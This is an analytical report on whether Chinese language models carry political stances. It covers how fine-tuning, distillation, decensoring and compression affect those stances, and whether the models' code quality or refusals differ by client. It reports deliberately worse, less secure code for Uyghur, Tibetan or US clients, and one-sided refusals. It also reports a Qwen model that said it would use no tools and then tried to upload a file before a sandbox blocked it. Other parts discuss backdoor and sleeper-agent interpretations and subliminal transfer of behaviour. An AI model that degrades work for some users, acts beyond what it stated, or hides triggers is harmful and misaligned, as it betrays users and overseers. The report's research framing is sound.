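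A Chinese persona may have little effect because models are bad at imitating any national population, not because American values are hard to change. It is easy to make a model argue for a particular value. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to follow a single value above all others, that value rose to first place every time. Imitating a whole population is much harder. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from 15 countries would, the answers were so far off that people from a different country would have been a better guide. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' portrayals of different countries all clustered near the middle of the scale.

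### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

Chinese models answer questions about Chinese culture better than American models do. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six Chinese and four American models 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture, with web search turned off. The questions covered history, literature, opera, poetry and famous people. The Chinese models scored higher by 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions.

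Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 answered every multiple-choice and fill-in question correctly, and 83% of the short-answer questions. GPT-5.1 got only 21% of the short-answer questions right. When asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, for example, it included one about a different festival and one about a snowy river. There were only 29 short-answer questions, and the graders were strict, rejecting one of Claude's answers for being too brief. The questions came from a public collection, so some models may have seen them in training.

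Liu, Zhao and colleagues' study measures knowledge rather than values, as C-Eval and SLAVA do, although they present it as a test of cultural differences between models. A model can know a culture well without giving the moral answers typical of it. For example, Kimi K2 did best on Chinese culture in their study, but Haslett and colleagues found that its moral answers, like those of nine other Chinese models, were closer to those of Americans.

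Llama, Gemma and Qwen have all evidently learned something about which societies have similar values, but that doesn't determine which society's values appear in their own answers. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between the models' internal representations of 43 countries with the distances between those countries in the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.52 for Alibaba's Qwen, 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma. Qwen's lead may not mean much, since the two American models also reached about 0.5 at other stages of their processing.

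## Do mandated stances survive fine-tuning, distillation and decensoring?

Companies outside China often build products on Chinese open-weight models, so official Chinese positions could reach people who don't know that a Chinese model is involved. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Cursor's coding model and Harvey's legal model descend from Moonshot AI's Kimi. Thomson Reuters derived its in-house model from Alibaba's Qwen, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Luria writes for Hirundo, which sells fixes for open-weight models and so benefits if the problem looks large, but the two percentages come from Hugging Face and a research paper.

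CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* puts Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion by October 2026. In August 2025, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) counted about 444 million. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one company may download the same model hundreds of times and a single download can serve millions of customers. But the growth is consistent with ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), which argues that Chinese developers can compete abroad despite restrictions on their models.

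Altering a model can change whether it answers sensitive questions, whether its answers are correct, and whether it repeats the official line in unrelated work. Studies often treat these as one result. A model may stop refusing questions about Tiananmen, for example, but answer them with the official account or invented details. It may get the facts right when asked but still call Taiwan a Chinese province in a travel guide. A mandated stance is completely gone only if the model answers correctly and also leaves the official line out of unrelated work.

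### Further training

Developers who adapt a model for a new market often start with continued pretraining, another round of next-word prediction on text such as Japanese web pages. They may then fine-tune the model on sample tasks. Both steps change the weights only to improve predictions on the new material. If that material never mentions Taiwan or Tiananmen, the training doesn't directly target the model's answers about them, though those answers may still shift as a side effect.

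Ito and Takaguchi found that six Japanese companies had released at least 19 open-weight models based on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. Qwen was attractive because it handles Japanese well and its licence restricts commercial use less than Llama's does. Government-backed projects list some of these models as "domestic base models", a label that Ito and Takaguchi think requires caution.

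Ito and Takaguchi tested four unnamed Japanese models based on Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. The 300 questions came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in August 2024 to accompany China's testing standard. They concerned overthrowing the state, harming national security or the national image, and dividing the country. Ito and Takaguchi asked the questions in simplified Chinese and counted answers that contained a refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or a reservation, such as "as an AI language model".

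The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time on average, and the Llama models 5.8%. The four Japanese models scored 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%. When asked how to support divisive activities within Taiwan's democratic movement, the model that scored 11% cited China's constitution and called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". The model that scored 35.7% described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company would have had little reason to train a model to give either answer, so both very likely came from Qwen.

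The percentages are harder to interpret than these two answers. Many of the questions asked for help with wrongdoing, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse them out of general caution. Llama 2 13B refused or expressed reservations 21.3% of the time, more often than three of the four Japanese models did. Counting phrases also misses fluent answers that state the official position. Ito and Takaguchi partly addressed this by reading individual answers, and confirmed that two of the Japanese models had lost much of their Chinese political character.

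A bigger gap in the evidence is that the study leaves out the models' names, so nobody can compare each Japanese model with the version of Qwen it came from. The Qwen models in the test scored between 29.7% and 67%, so a Japanese model's 35.7% could be a large reduction or hardly any change.

All four models, from three companies, went through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain why two kept a clear Chinese stance and two did not. The version each company started from might explain the difference. Ito and Takaguchi's list of 19 models includes one from ABEJA based on Alibaba's finished assistant, while several others appear to start from versions without Alibaba's final post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs that this post-training changed how a Qwen model handles sensitive Chinese subjects, so a company that starts from a version without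 it may have less to remove.

Informal tests of other fine-tuned models also had mixed results. In 2024 Leonard Lin, who wrote *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, tried some of the Dolphin models, which other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen 2. He found little or no sign of the Chinese restrictions, according to Willison (2024). In October 2026 Ozerov tested newer fine-tuned versions of Qwen and found that some leaned less towards China than the originals and endorsed official positions less often. He warns, however, that the original lean "can still creep out".

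### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and doesn't receive its weights. A political stance can pass to the student if those outputs include political answers. It might also pass through subtle patterns in outputs on unrelated subjects.

DeepSeek made six smaller models by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave all six roughly 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The smaller models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen, and in most of them the model wrote some reasoning before it refused or gave a stock answer. In one case, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then declined to answer. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored replies may have been among the 800,000 samples.

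They then tested training sets that do include such replies, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a small number of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. On 200 other questions about Taiwan, the model censored 82% of its replies after training on ten censored answers and 95.5% after training on 30. When they replaced the ten censored answers with ten copies of the same short refusal, the rate was 98.5%, probably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

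The added answers had little effect on the student's other abilities. It solved 81.2% of a set of maths problems with 30 of them in its training data and 84.6% with none, and it did slightly better on two other tests. But the censorship also spread to other Chinese subjects, and the student more often skipped its reasoning on science questions. A company that distils a Chinese model for general conversation could therefore copy its politics by accident if political answers make up about 3% of the training data. The risk is much smaller if the company distils only mathematics or code.

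CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested that narrower case in 2026 by using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance tasks to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, describes 152 pairs of prompts that the company used to separate Chinese censorship from general caution. Each pair had one prompt about a Chinese subject, such as the Great Leap Forward, and one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine.

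Models from four companies graded each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human ones (a correlation of 0.948). A model's gap is the difference between its scores on two paired topics, so a model that scored 90 on the Holodomor and 45 on the Great Leap Forward would have a gap of 45 points. A model that was cautious about all famines would score low on both and have a gap near zero. DeepSeek's gap on the main political pairs was 45.45 points. Every student model's gap stayed within one point of the original GPT-OSS model's.

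The difference was also clear in individual answers. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti (2026) gives these examples in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, and points out that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, some of which hesitate to use any model derived from a Chinese one. CTGT says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones.

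Several readers of the post objected that the result was obvious, because the training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. cgorlla replied that this was the point of the test. In earlier experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher model with a preference for owls generated only number sequences, and a student model trained on them acquired the same preference. If political stances could spread this way, DeepSeek's finance exercises might transmit them. CTGT used only 220 training prompts, so longer training on DeepSeek's outputs would be a harder test.

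The owl effect appeared only when teacher and student belonged to the same model family, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread through harmless text. The researchers altered the internal activity of two teachers, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen2.5, and trained students only on benign outputs. When tested on 100 harmful requests, the students showed some of the teachers' unwanted behaviour. In Llama 2 the transfer had a sharp threshold, so a mild change to the teacher could have very different effects from a strong one. The requests were not about Chinese politics, so the study does not show whether stances on that subject spread the same way.

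The result may therefore depend on the student model's origin. GPT-OSS had no Chinese stance before or after CTGT's training. A Qwen student that was equally unaffected by its teacher would still have whatever stance Alibaba had given it. It might also pick up more from a Chinese teacher if the two models were closely related. CTGT's founder thinks transfer is most likely when both teacher and student are Chinese, and said the company planned to test such a pair using Qwen.

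DeepSeek's own distilled models are some evidence against a large effect of the base model's origin. The four based on Qwen censored 0.26 to 0.30% of the prompts, only slightly more than the two based on Llama, which censored 0.15% and 0.25%. But Naseh and colleagues were looking for refusals and stock replies like R1's, so they might not have counted answers in which a Qwen-based model gave a milder version of the official account in different words.

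### Retrained versions of R1

Decensoring is a deliberate attempt to remove the restrictions. The American search company Perplexity released the best-known early example, R1 1776, in February 2025. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's developer interface, the model refused none of them and gave no stock answers.

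R1 1776's answers were not always better than the original R1's, though. Naseh and colleagues found a way to make the original R1 answer almost all of the same prompts in full, then asked two OpenAI models which model's answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 62.5% of the time. In one case, GPT-4.1 objected that R1 1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

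These comparisons can't show how often either model is wrong, because a judge had to pick a winner even when both answers were good or both were bad. The judges could also make mistakes about little-known dissidents. But the result fits other evidence that censored models have often learned facts they leave out of their answers. Once the original R1 started to answer, Perplexity's retraining offered little improvement. The retraining may have done more to make the model answer than to teach it history.

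Microsoft released another retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. Microsoft intended it to answer questions that the original blocked and to produce less harmful content.

### Compression

Compressing a decensored model can bring back its censorship. Rager and colleagues, who searched models for refused topics, also examined a smaller version of R1 1776 based on Llama. At full precision, it answered questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. When they compressed it to 8 bits, it again refused in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

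Developers usually store each of a model's weights as a 16-bit number. Compressing the model to 8 bits rounds each weight to one of only 256 levels. This barely changes most answers, and hosting companies and people with ordinary computers often do it because it roughly halves the memory the model needs.

Compressing a decensored model by rounding its weights could undo the decensoring if the retraining changed the weights only slightly. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, and retraining moved one weight from 0.521 to 0.518. Both round to 0.52, so after compression that weight is the same in the censored and decensored models. If this happens to enough weights, some of the old behaviour may return.

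Another possible explanation is that compression brings out refusals in models distilled from R1 generally, rather than specifically reversing Perplexity's work. That would also explain why Rager and colleagues, who apparently used a compressed copy, found many more refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B than Naseh and colleagues did. Asking that model and Perplexity's the same questions at both levels of precision would settle this.

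A compressed copy of a model may not behave as the full-precision version did in tests, so two users of R1 1776 could get different answers just because they use different hosts.

### Edited versions of Qwen

By 2026 several companies were offering altered versions of newer Chinese models. In July Multiverse Computing announced in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) that it had found and removed the weights responsible for restrictions on certain topics. In October Hirundo and Interpretic AI published before-and-after scores for their own versions of Qwen.

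Interpretic AI edited Qwen3.8-27B and released the result on 31 October. It tested the original and edited versions on Pan and Xu's 145 Chinese-language questions, 113 of them politically sensitive. A model judge classed 98 of the original model's answers to the 113 sensitive questions as censored, compared with four of the edited version's, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic AI describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. Its model page doesn't name the judge or mention any human check of the scores.

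Hirundo uses "behavioral unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget one behaviour and keep its other abilities. It measured the results on CCPC-500, 500 questions it wrote itself. The score is the share of answers that a judge considered censored, biased or propagandistic.

A hobbyist's page, *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. The page's test required each answer to contain at least one specified fact and no phrases from the official account.

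| Original model | Who altered it | What the score counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | Censored answers, of 113 | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo | Censored or slanted answers, of 500 | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | Censored or slanted answers, of 500 | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A hobbyist | Factual answers, of 18 | 10 | 12 |

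The commercial results are too large to be a scoring artefact, but they probably overstate how well the edits worked. Both companies tested models they had altered themselves, and Hirundo earns money from fixing models. A company that writes its own questions can also remove only the behaviour those questions detect. Interpretic AI used someone else's questions, which is better, but they were public, and without a paper or code outsiders can't tell whether it used them to design the edit. No independent replication of either company's results had appeared by 1 November, though other researchers can run one because both companies released their weights.

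Interpretic AI also tested the political questions only in Chinese. An earlier public project, SpeechMap, found that Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, but also censored it in English and occasionally in Finnish. Chinese was therefore a demanding test, but the results don't show how the edited model answers questions in English.

The hobbyist's adapter added only two correct answers on Qwen3.8, although the same training data had raised a model from the Qwen3.6 generation to 18 out of 18. Attaching an adapter made for Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 did just as well. A test of 18 questions is weak evidence, and a better method might have worked. Still, the result suggests that a treatment that works on one generation of Qwen may not work on the next, so each new release needs its own test.

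The contrast with Interpretic AI's result on the same original model may also arise because the two tests measure different things. An answer that discusses Tiananmen at length without saying that soldiers killed civilians could pass a test for censorship but fail a test of factual accuracy. Interpretic AI cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

Removing one kind of refusal can weaken others. A crude edit that made a model less likely to refuse requests of any kind would lower its political censorship score, but would also make it more likely to help someone build a weapon. Multiverse Computing and Hirundo say their altered models still refuse harmful requests. Albergotti concludes from the CTGT study that if outsiders can remove censorship so easily, they can remove safety restrictions too.

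### Slant beyond political questions

Most of these tests ask a model directly about sensitive subjects, so they can't show whether a slant remains in tasks where the user didn't ask for a political opinion. The closest evidence comes from decision models, which are small models that return a quick judgement instead of written text. Companies use them to decide what their other AI systems may answer, look up or do. Many of the most popular decision models are based on Qwen.

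*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports a test by Hirundo of how such models treated 496 pairs of similar requests, one about China and one about somewhere else. Perplexity's model rated the requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction on a 100-point scale. The gap was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model, 23.1 for one from the vLLM Semantic Router project and −0.2 for OpenAI's equivalent. Perplexity, Cloudflare and the vLLM project had no obvious reason to make their models stricter about China, so ordinary fine-tuning had probably left some of Qwen's behaviour in place.

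Hirundo released patches for 17 of these models and says they reduced the gap by 46 to 82%. Because each patch changes only the Qwen part of a model, the reduction supports Hirundo's claim that the slant came from Qwen, but it doesn't prove that all of the slant did. Google's decision model had a gap of 5.1 points, so Chinese ancestry isn't the only possible cause of a gap.

The reductions are also smaller than those Hirundo reports for direct political questions. A patch that cut a 16-point gap by 46 to 82% would leave about 3 to 9 points, while Hirundo's edits of Qwen removed more than 90% of the censored or slanted answers on its own test. This comparison is rough because the models and scores differ. But it fits Ozerov's finding that a fine-tuned Qwen can still show its original lean, and it suggests that a slant may be harder to remove from routine judgements than from answers about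 Tiananmen.

A stronger test would repeat the CEIAS questions about 36 other countries on Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V3.2 before and after decensoring. If the altered version answered questions about Tiananmen accurately but still described Australia's foreign policy in the Chinese government's phrases, decensoring would have removed only the most visible part of the stance.

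## Do national differences show up in the work models do?

A company that uses Qwen to write software needs to know whether the model does equally good work for every client, even if the company never asks it about Taiwan or Tiananmen. To test this, researchers give a model the same task many times and change only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as who the work is for. These tests can reveal a slant that wouldn't show up in answers to direct questions. Some of them also don't require a definition of "balanced", because researchers can check whether an attack on the finished program works.

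The results suggest that some Chinese models write less secure code for clients that Beijing dislikes. However, the evidence comes from three companies that sell security or AI services, and it covers few models and tasks.

### Political words in coding prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the earliest of these tests. The American security company ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's products could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases about the client, such as "run by Uyghurs", to the system prompt. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these phrases. A model judge rated how secure each program was. On 85 programs that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

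When prompts had no added phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same baseline test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

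Each combination of phrases produced at most 250 programs, and the Tibet example appears to be the largest rise among the 121 combinations. If the true rate were 19% for all of them, the highest observed rate could still reach around 25% by chance. The Tibet figure therefore probably exaggerates the effect. The similar effects of several phrases on subjects sensitive in China are more convincing.

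CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs. The site had a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but R1 left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws; 35% protected passwords poorly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

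R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. A smaller, distilled version of R1 based on Meta's Llama often showed even stronger biases than the full model. However, Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled versions censored well under 1% of sensitive political prompts. If both results are right, distillation can pass on a bias in code without passing on many refusals.

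### The same program for different clients

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. According to the firm's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

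These figures compare requests for a US agency with requests that name no client, so they don't show how the models would handle requests for a Chinese or Brazilian agency. Software for any government might be more complicated and leave more room for mistakes. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals the firm could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, across five models.

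Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, which Luria published in October 2026, includes a Chinese client for comparison. Hirundo asked the model for a small web application where each user could save a secret that nobody else should see, changing only the phrase that named the client. It then attacked each working program with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, an open benchmark from the university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, and counted a program as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded.

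The model built 190 programs for each named client and 380 for neutral ones, where the prompt named either nobody or a football fan club. Hirundo also ran a smaller test that added an instruction to write secure code, with 70 programs for the US contractor and 140 for neutral clients. It then repeated everything with a version of the model that it had altered to remove Chinese political positions. SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026) gives these results:

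| Clients compared | Flaw counted | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Leaks users' secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defence contractor and neutral clients, with a security instruction | Exploitable | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

The main flaw was that programs checked whether a user had logged in, but not whether the secret they requested belonged to them. Attacks succeeded against 1,144 of the 1,840 programs, but a standard code scanner flagged only two.

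All three gaps are in the direction Hirundo expected, but their size is uncertain. With 190 programs per client, the 11-point gap between the two contractors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. Every program came from one model doing one kind of task, so the result may not apply to other software.

The effect of the alteration is even less certain. The contractors' gap may have fallen from 11 points to 1 by chance, although the change for the Hong Kong group is harder to explain that way. The altered model also wrote safer programs for neutral clients, with leaks falling from 37% to 30%, so the alteration may have improved the model's code in general as well as removing a political bias. It also greatly reduced the model's censored and slanted answers, but that doesn't show that those answers and the gaps in code safety had the same cause.

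Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that the code was poor for everyone. A buyer would need other security checks even if the model treated all clients equally. SecurityLab reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the Qwen team had not responded by 1 November.

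### Sabotage or accident?

None of these tests shows that a developer wanted its model to harm particular clients. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Luria describes the two companies' results as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the models to sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears. But a backdoor usually means a hidden way in for whoever planted it, while any attacker could use the flaws that Hirundo found. The flaws also appeared in 59% of the programs for the Chinese contractor, which would be strange if they were sabotage. A saboteur might choose ordinary-looking mistakes because they are deniable, so the mistakes alone can't show whether they were deliberate.

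CrowdStrike suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. If DeepSeek trained R1 to give official answers about Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, the model may have learned to associate those names with something bad. That association could then make its code worse when a prompt mentions them.

A model might also do poor work when it comes close to refusing. In one of Booz Allen's tests, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 considered refusing to write air-defence software because of a rule against military work. It wrote the program anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist. This is one example, but it shows how a content rule could unintentionally lower the quality of a model's work.

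A third possibility is that models imitate code they were trained on for similar organisations. If small campaign groups tend to publish less secure websites than large companies, a model may write weaker code for a campaign group from any country. Hirundo partly controls for this when it compares two defence contractors, but not when it compares a Hong Kong democracy group with a football club.

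Researchers could separate these explanations by naming groups that other governments dislike and by testing models before and after post-training. CrowdStrike included Islamic State among the clients named in its prompts, but did not report a separate rate of insecure code for it. If the code for Islamic State were as insecure as the code for Uyghurs, a general reaction to controversial names would be more likely than a specifically Chinese one.

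A case from October 2026 raised similar questions about intent. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote that it would use no tools, then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model answered normally when Cohere repeated the prompt.

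Outside researchers thought a quirk of training was a more likely explanation than espionage. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the security company Check Point later replayed the task and found that the destination varied, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to collect data at one address. The Alibaba address might come from examples in the model's training, but nobody outside Alibaba can check.

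### Refusals and wording in routine work

Political differences are easier to see when a model refuses a task. Booz Allen wrote ten pairs of requests for US government work, each with one version about China and one about Russia. One pair asked for software to detect state hackers, either China's Volt Typhoon or Russia's Cozy Bear. A model that objects to all such work should refuse both versions.

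Booz Allen says that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That can't be exactly right, because the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%. The paired design is still good evidence that the models treated China differently, though it covers only ten subjects, several involving weapons. Booz Allen uses its results to argue for banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure, and promotes its testing services in the same report.

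A model can also add a political position to the work it does. In tests for Vals AI, Ozerov gave models tasks that touched on politics only indirectly, and some inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model was among them, so a user can get the Chinese government's wording without using a Chinese product. A user who hasn't asked whether Taiwan is a country may have no reason to check for such terms. Ozerov reports this only for some tasks and models, and doesn't establish how often it happens. CEIAS found a related effect in Chinese models' answers about other countries.

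Ozerov tested Chinese models as coding agents in two programs, Pi and DeepSeek's own, and found that they typically refuse less and lean less towards China than they otherwise do. The cause is unclear. Instructions about software may make a model act as if it is working for a foreign company. That would fit Ozerov's finding that models generally leaned less towards China when told they were deployed in the United States.

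This result is compatible with the code-security tests. Ozerov measured what models say about China inside a coding tool, while CrowdStrike and Hirundo measured the quality of the code that models write. An agent could describe the Tiananmen protests accurately and still write a less secure website for a Uyghur group.

A developer's home country made little difference to which software products its coding agent recommended, at least in English. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked two Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 60 questions, such as which maps or payment service to use. In English, 95 to 96% of each model's main recommendations were Western products. For adding an AI chatbot to an app, Claude recommended Anthropic every time, and Kimi K3 most often chose Claude. Neither Chinese model ever made its own developer the top choice.

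When the requests were in Chinese, the share of answers recommending at least one company that mainly serves China rose to 24% for Claude, 33% for Kimi and 49% for GLM. Many of these changes were practical. Google Maps, for example, doesn't work properly in mainland China. All the requests came from American internet addresses, so the models must have inferred the user's needs from the language. Each model ran in its own developer's coding tool, and the tools' hidden instructions could explain some of the differences, including Claude's tendency to favor Anthropic.

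### Advice in international crises

Governments are also considering language models for military and diplomatic planning. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models differ in the advice they give. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In the escalation scenarios, a model might choose between attacking, threatening force and doing neither. Swapping the countries involved produced 66,473 questions. The questions had no correct answers, so the benchmark measures how aggressive a model's advice is rather than its quality.

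The one Chinese model among the seven, Alibaba's Qwen2, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did two American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest version of Llama 3.1. *Hawkish AI?*, published later by CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the benchmark, added DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's advice on escalation was similar to that of Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama model, and its advice on the other three subjects showed no distinctive pattern.

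CSIS presents this as a tendency that DeepSeek shares with "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2". Its results support a weaker claim, because two of the four most escalatory models are American. The large number of questions gives a precise score for each model, but the comparison between countries is based on two Chinese models, five American ones and one French one. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

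All eight models gave more aggressive advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The differences between countries were indistinguishable across DeepSeek, Gemini and the larger Llama model, so a bias toward Beijing is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's results. The cause may instead be training text that discusses American and British military action more often than Chinese or Russian action, but the benchmark did not test this.

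## Are models from different developers converging in values?

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models give similar answers about personal morality, which raises the question of whether models in general are becoming alike. "Convergence" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

- Models may give similar average answers today. To show this, researchers have to ask many models the same questions and compare the gaps between models with something else, such as the gaps between groups of people.
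- Models may be growing more alike over time. This requires giving the same test to several generations of models.
- Larger models may share a structure of preferences, so that they rank possible outcomes in a similar order. This requires rankings from models of many sizes.

### Similar answers on most political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested models' average answers. It collected 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations. It combined each issue with 1,000 of the requests and had eight models answer each prompt five times in November 2024. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2. One of the Llama models then sorted the texts by stance, from wholly supportive to wholly critical.

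For each issue, the researchers compared two models' stances using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest divergence between any two models, averaged over all the issues, was only 0.02. It was below 0.01 for models of different sizes from the same family.

The models differed most on China's internet restrictions and political system. The largest Qwen model often wrote neutrally about the restrictions, while the others were critical. It usually wrote positively about the political system and almost never negatively.

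An average over 212 issues can hide such exceptions. Two models that diverged by 0.5 on two issues and by 0.01 on the other 210 would still have an average divergence below 0.015. The list also includes 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which almost any developer would want a critical answer. Lim and Röttger used the same measure on issues from Chinese and American news and found an average divergence of about 0.056 between the two countries' models. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts were different, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of issues.

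Röttger and colleagues compared the models' positions on 20 issues with answers from users of the voting-advice website iSideWith. On 17 of the issues, all the models, including Qwen, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models were sometimes further left than Democrats. For example, every model clearly opposed the death penalty, while Democrats were almost evenly divided on it. The website's users are volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

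### Similar wording

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how similar models' answers are in open-ended writing. The researchers gave 25 models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists.

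The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with an Alibaba model, so it was about as similar to an American model as to a Chinese one. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

A score of 0.8 partly reflects the subject and format that any two answers to the same request share. Jiang and colleagues give scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

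This criticism explains only part of the effect. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But it is unclear whether models are more alike than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. In their test of 15 newer American models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

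These results are mainly about creative habits. Two models could choose the same metaphor and still disagree about Taiwan.

### Do larger models share preferences?

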